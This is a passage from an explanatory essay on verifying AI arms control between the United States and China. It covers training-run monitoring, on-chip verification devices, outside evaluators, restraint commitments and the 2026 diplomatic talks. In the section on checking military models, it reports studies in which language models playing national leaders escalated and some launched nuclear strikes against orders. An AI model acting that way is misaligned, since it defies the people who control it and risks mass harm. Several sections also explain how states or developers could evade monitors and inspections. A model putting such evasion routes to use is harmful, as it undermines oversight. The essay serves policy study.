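| **Easy to recognise, mixed site** | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| **Hard to recognise, mixed site** | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| **Hard to recognise, mixed site, half the leakage removed** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the third and fourth rows, no level of access satisfies both sides, even though both would gain from an agreement that worked. The last row is why engineers are trying to build monitoring that reveals less. Such monitoring would help little with exploits, because the fact an inspector would want to check is often the one that has to stay secret.

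### Monitoring large training runs

Like missile silos, AI data centres are easy to spot, but like biotechnology plants, they can have more than one use, and the same building may serve office workers and spies. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Companies would keep records that they could not secretly alter. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for a visit if the two did not match.

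This could warn a rival of a large training run before the model was finished. It would not show what the model could do, and it would miss improvements that come from letting an existing model reason for longer.

The monitoring could reveal much more than either side wanted. A visitor might learn how fast a state could mobilise its computers and which sites did national security work. Even summary reports could expose how often a company ran experiments or its chips failed. A rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Daley therefore wants a system that lets the inspected side check exactly what the monitors collect, keep and pass on. He cites research that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile government.

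A state could evade the agreement by building a secret cluster or by splitting one run among several companies or countries. Better algorithms could also let a run below the threshold produce a model the threshold was meant to catch, without anyone breaking a rule. If the monitors discovered a forbidden run only after somebody had copied the finished model, they would have provided no warning.

No technical fix would settle how much evidence is enough. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which opponents of a test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible but difficult and risky, and supporters and opponents disagreed about how much risk of cheating to accept. With AI, politicians who dislike an agreement could raise one imaginable evasion after another. Each demand for more access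 would increase the other side's fear of spying.

Daley suggests that scientists from both countries start testing monitoring methods before diplomats take fixed positions. A similar group worked on detecting nuclear tests, but the work took two decades, and AI monitors would have to revise their methods far more often.

He also limits his proposal to rivals who both value warning. A leader who expects a small advantage to become permanent would have little reason to give warning. Two closely matched states might even take more risks once they knew how close they were.

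### Putting the monitor inside the chip

Some researchers propose attaching the monitor to the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a second processor, sealed in with an AI chip, that could verifiably report what the chip had done or would be allowed to do. In principle, a state could confirm, without seeing the model or its training data, that a rival's data centre had followed an agreed rule.

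The rival would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a hidden flaw in a physical seal might be harder to find than one in code. They suggest that experts from both sides design the device together and justify every choice. If that proved impossible, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever their results differed. They think this might raise the extra cost from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

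States would also need to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, inspectors from each bloc and detailed tests of a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test one device in a thousand, the chance that they test at least one tampered device is 1 − 0.999^*n*, where *n* is the number of tampered devices.

| Tampered devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
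| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

If the test can recognise tampering, checking a sample of chips would probably catch a state that used tampered ones to train a frontier model, because training would take a great many of them. But Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a finished model from the system might take only one compromised device. Sampling is therefore much better at stopping secret training than at stopping theft.

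Instead of tampering with the devices, a state could make chips without them or stockpile older chips in an unregistered data centre. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of factories, chips and data centres, and expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations. That would give states another reason to enter each other's networks, though an agency searching for a hidden data centre could at least cite an agreed rule.

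### Letting outsiders into the companies

An evaluator inside a company can learn things that monitoring the company's chips could not reveal, such as how fast its unreleased models are improving. A rival that trusted a study like METR's of Anthropic would have less reason to assume the worst.

That trust is the main difficulty for a foreign government. Anthropic's redactions would force officials in Beijing to rely on the judgement of an American organisation. They would trust a team with Chinese members more, but Anthropic would have more to fear from it. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here as much as it does to inspecting a missile base.

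Evaluators can also test only what they receive. A company could withhold its newest model or supply it without the software that makes it most capable. A government could move its most sensitive work to a laboratory evaluators never visit. Permanent access to training records would make it harder to withhold a model, because evaluators could ask what had become of each large run, but it would not help them find a laboratory they didn't know about.

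### Promising not to use a lead

A government could also try to show that it would not abuse its lead, while leaving its rival unsure how large that lead is. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so.

They see two reasons an ordinary promise might not hold. First, a penalty that matters today, such as a damaged reputation, might mean little to a country that AI had made overwhelmingly strong, so an aggressive government could behave well until it had the lead and then break its word. Second, the leaders who made the promise may be replaced, or power may change them.

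Suppose a rival is 95 per cent sure that the present American government is benign, but sees a 20 per cent chance that an aggressive one will replace it before the AI is ready. The rival can then be only 76 per cent sure (0.95 × 0.8) that a benign government will control the AI. In the earlier model of a discovered intrusion, 76 per cent was enough to justify restraint when the victim needed to be two-thirds sure that its rival was benign, but not when the victim's power grid was exposed and the threshold rose to 86 per cent.

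A president could make the promise in public, so that breaking it would be embarrassing. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the country. Patell and Guest see more potential in technically harder measures that would change what the United States could do. These include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that sets out how it should behave, and using hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities.

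A rival could read a published specification and test whether the public model followed it, but it could not see the instructions given to a military version. A developer can also retrain a model to ignore a rule. The rival would still need inspectors to know which version the armed forces were running.

But the promise does not have to be perfect. A rival may doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain it first, or that it would use the advantage to destroy another country. In that case, Patell and Guest argue, a modest increase in trust could be enough to prevent an attack. That trust might need to last only until the rival caught up.

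The promise would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A boast by an American chief executive could therefore undo some of what diplomats had achieved.

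### Checking a military model

Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. Researchers are learning to interpret the inner workings of models, but their methods cannot yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept.

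Inspectors could test a model in simulated crises, which could expose a dangerous tendency before an army relied on it. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated to some extent, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders.

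Inspections would not show how much the army let the model decide. A state could present a cautious model to inspectors and install another one after they left, which is far easier than replacing a missile. States might also find inspections unacceptable. The US plan to link its military forces, for example, uses AI to sort incoming information and covers nuclear command and control, so anyone who examined the AI closely could learn about some of the country's most sensitive systems.

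Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for formal AI arms control. In the meantime, they suggest confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. For example, two armies could tell each other how they test AI before using it. These descriptions could be false, but an honest army could use them to correct some of its rival's worst guesses while giving up little.

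### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have so far chosen talks over inspections. In September 2026 they held a dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical, though the White House calls the subject "super intelligence".

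Neither account defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer the call. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche doubts that either government knows how to convince the other that an AI agent in its infrastructure was not part of an attack.

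The American warning to Russia in 2016 suggests that a working hotline would not be enough to reduce suspicion. A government that had ordered an attack could also call and blame a runaway agent. The caller would be more convincing if it handed over the agent's code and the addresses it was using, because these could help the victim find and remove it. An attacker that gave such help would undermine its own operation, so the help is closer to a costly signal than an apology is.

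According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the two countries also expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would reveal testing methods but not results. It could still be useful because two governments that tested models the same way would disagree less about what a published score meant.

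Competition over chips continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China said both sides had promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Trump then announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

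Bessent was more specific. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This would go further than Xi's agreement with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the new commitment in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account says AI should remain under human control but, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes, mentions no specific limits on military systems.

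TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor that commitment. One commander might approve a whole operation and let AI choose every target, while another might confirm each strike after a few seconds' thought. Both could claim to have kept a human involved, and an outsider would struggle to tell either from a commander who actually made the decisions. The commitment therefore gives a rival little to check, though it may still shape how the two armies write their own rules.

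Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Straits Times preview of the talks, thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead. If Chan is right, a shrinking lead could make Trump less willing.

The chip restrictions could make later monitoring harder. Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to develop its own. A monitoring device in American chips would reveal nothing about data centres that used only Chinese chips, unless Beijing agreed to put it in those chips too.

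A Taiwanese report, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), says the next AI dialogue was due on 27 November and that both sides had been working on its agenda and participants. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
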